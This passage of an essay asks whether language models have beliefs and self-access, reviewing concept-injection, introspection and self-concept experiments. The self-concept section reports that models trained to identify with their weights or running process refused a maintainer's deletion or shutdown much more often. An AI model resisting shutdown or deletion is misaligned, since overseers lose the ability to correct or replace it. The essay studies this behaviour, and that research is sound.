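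One could object that this holds the model to a higher standard than people. If we know our own beliefs by considering the world, perhaps a model that does the same knows its beliefs too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this transparent procedure as one of several notions of introspection. Their criticisms concern a stronger notion, on which a system has further states that represent its first-order states.

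The transparent procedure is not enough to answer some questions. If the nurse asks how the model reached its conclusion, or whether it believes the patient has sepsis or is only assuming so as a precaution, the model cannot answer by thinking about the patient alone. Researchers can learn more about self-access from these questions.

### How a model says it adds

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

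Schoolbooks explain addition that way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from similar text. It acquired its actual method separately in training. The model's report therefore reflects a learned description rather than access to its computation.

People make the same sort of mistake. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a close parallel in language models. When the examples in a prompt always listed the correct answer first, models tended to choose the first answer to a new question and to justify it on other grounds.

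The shoppers knew they believed their stockings were the best, but they were wrong about why they believed it. Likewise, Claude's mistake about how it added 36 and 59 is no evidence that it lacked the belief that they make 95. The steps of its addition are more like the processing of binocular disparity, which nobody expects a viewer to report.

### Injecting a concept

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models, in work that Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) had announced the previous October. He required four things of a report:

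- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training fails this test, although the statement is true.
- The dependence is internal, so the model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
- The model represents the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have noticed nothing about itself.

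Lindsey obtained a pattern for the concept BREAD by recording the model's activations when he asked it to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation, where the prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses the same design, the question to the model is "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

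A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would have about a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in 100 trials, but even that rate is far below 20 per cent.

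To check whether the injections simply made the model answer "yes", Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The injections did not make it answer "yes" to these. The model may also have claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about bread. He therefore told it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about bread without claiming a detection. The detection rate was still 18 per cent. Most failures were simple denials, though in one case, after an injection of OCEAN, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

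In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's previous reply, where it made no sense, and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected BREAD into the activations from before that reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model therefore seems to use its earlier states, as well as the text, to judge whether it intended a word.

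The injection experiments show, at most, that the model has access to a concept. Having a thought about bread does not require believing anything about it, and nobody asked the model whether it took anything to be true. Lindsey also acknowledges that he has not directly shown the kind of representation his fourth condition requires.

### Detecting that something is unusual

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injections with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of the injections and Llama 31.7 per cent, again without false alarms. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

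If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes would probably be related to it, such as "sea" for OCEAN. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They think the correct names appear because an injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept. In support of this, when they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected injections about as often but named the concept less often when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses also came after about 12 words, while correct ones could take more than 40.

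Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections make models agree with strange claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the layers where its reports were more specific, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so they still think there is a real effect at those layers.

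Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect any irregularity, whether in their activations or in the prompt. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could report only an injection or nothing unusual, they often reported an injection in these trials too. When they could also attribute the irregularity to the prompt, they still failed to distinguish injections from unusual prompts. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the models cannot monitor themselves, since a system could represent a thought without knowing where it came from. But a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number was too high would also detect injections, without having any self-knowledge.

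Results from smaller models conflict. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked about injections was up to 39.1 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" if a concept had been injected earlier in the conversation. The injection hardly affected answers to factual questions, but it sometimes affected answers to confusing questions more than answers to the question about injections. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with between 4 and 12 billion weights did better than chance at identifying which of ten words the researchers had altered internally. Writing the concept's name in the text instead did not have this effect, so the models were not just responding to an odd word.

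By contrast, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in eight open models to report changes to their activations. Over 78,000 measurements, the models' answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The result does not refute Lindsey's, because Ferrara used operations such as scaling activations up or removing them, rather than adding the pattern of a concept, and none of the models had more than 15 billion weights.

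Ferrara's more interesting result is that probes could detect from the activations of two of the models whether he had changed anything, with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy. After training on changes of one kind, one model could report new examples of that kind almost perfectly. Before this training, the same model always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it was less confident in that answer after an intervention, so information about the change affected its output without being available for a direct answer.

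### Reports about competing beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to test access to beliefs rather than to injected concepts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions containing misleading claims, such as that the capital of France is New York. As each model reasoned, they measured how strongly its activations represented each answer. To do this, they inserted the activations into a separate run of the model, had it describe what they represented and counted how often each answer came up.

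False claims affected this measure much more than neutral mentions of the false answer did. Strengthening the representation of one answer also shifted the model towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of factual cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. However, a case counted as a success if the answer became more likely relative to its rival, even if the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

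The researchers then sorted the strengths into low, medium and high, labelled 1, 2 and 3. The model saw 30 questions with their labels, without being told what the labels meant, and had to predict the labels for other questions. On the factual questions, it did better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that models can monitor their beliefs.

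Singh and colleagues showed that the labels were predictable without any access to the model's beliefs. They trained classifiers on the model's initial representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context:

| Strength to predict | The model's accuracy | The classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
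| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifiers could learn from far more than 30 examples, but it does show that the names alone carry enough information. This may be because models retain facts about well-known places more firmly. A model could have learned that pattern from the examples without monitoring its own states.

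Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated this worry. When they left the question unchanged but injected a state representing the false answer, Gemma's predictions of "high" for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent. This shows that the predictions depend on the model's internal state. But Singh and colleagues point out that if the model was computing the label from the names, the injection could have disturbed that computation.

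Even if the model was monitoring something, what it monitored may not have been a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input, so an active representation of Paris counts as a belief about the capital of France. A model that was only considering Paris, or arguing against it, could have the same representation. The results therefore show, at most, that the model has access to how prominent a concept is.

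A better test would keep the proposition the same and vary the attitude. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F and ask another copy to suppose it. They could then remove any wording that would give the answer away and check whether each copy correctly reports its attitude.

### Teaching a model what it is

Models can also learn descriptions of themselves that do not depend on access to their own states. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* trained five open models on answers to questions about what they are. One version of each model learned to describe itself as its weights, another as the running process, and others as the model's family, goal or preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

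The descriptions nevertheless affected the models' choices. When a maintainer proposed deleting the weights, the versions that had learned to identify with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The versions that identified with the running process were 52 points more likely to refuse to end it. On the whole, the versions did not become more protective of everything. When asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same as itself, a version that identified with its preferences said yes 83 per cent of the time, and one that identified with its process never said yes.

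These were all multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so we do not know how the models would act in real ones. But the models did more than repeat phrases, since they applied the descriptions to questions that were not in the training data. On the functional reading, this is some evidence that a model can have something like a belief about itself. It is not evidence of self-access, because the same model gave five incompatible answers about what it is, depending on which dialogues it was trained on, and so is very unlikely to have found those answers by examining itself.

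Training a model to behave differently can also change how it describes itself. Lederman and Mahowald mention work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. This description was correct, and no one had supplied it. This is closer to self-access, although the model may have learned a general description along with the habit rather than checking its current state.

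### Part of belief or evidence for it

The best reason to deny that belief requires access to one's own states is that toddlers have beliefs without it. A toddler goes to the tin because she believes there are biscuits in it, and she has that belief before she learns to say "I believe". Davidson is right that a believer must be able to be wrong and to respond to its mistakes, but we can test for that by correcting the system and seeing what else changes.

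Shoemaker's argument suggests that self-access could still be evidence of belief in a system that reasons well and understands what beliefs are. If an adult told us that it was raining and sincerely denied believing it, we would wonder whether she had understood us. But a language model's denial may simply result from its training. Suppose the hospital's model says that the patient has sepsis, recommends postponing her surgery, and withdraws both statements when the diagnosis changes. It replies that it is a computer program and has no beliefs when asked whether it believes that she has sepsis. If its developers trained it to answer every such question this way, it would give the same answer whatever it represented about the patient, so the answer would be no evidence against the belief.

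A positive answer has the same weakness if training alone produced it. If the model reached that answer only by considering the patient, we would learn little more from it than from the diagnosis.

Access to its own states would still help a system correct its conclusions. If a laboratory discovers that it mixed up two blood samples, a doctor can work out which of her beliefs rest on those results and reconsider them. An assistant that cannot tell where its conclusions came from may have to wait for someone to point out each mistake. This inability doesn't show that the assistant lacks beliefs, because a three-year-old has beliefs and would be no better at tracing their sources.
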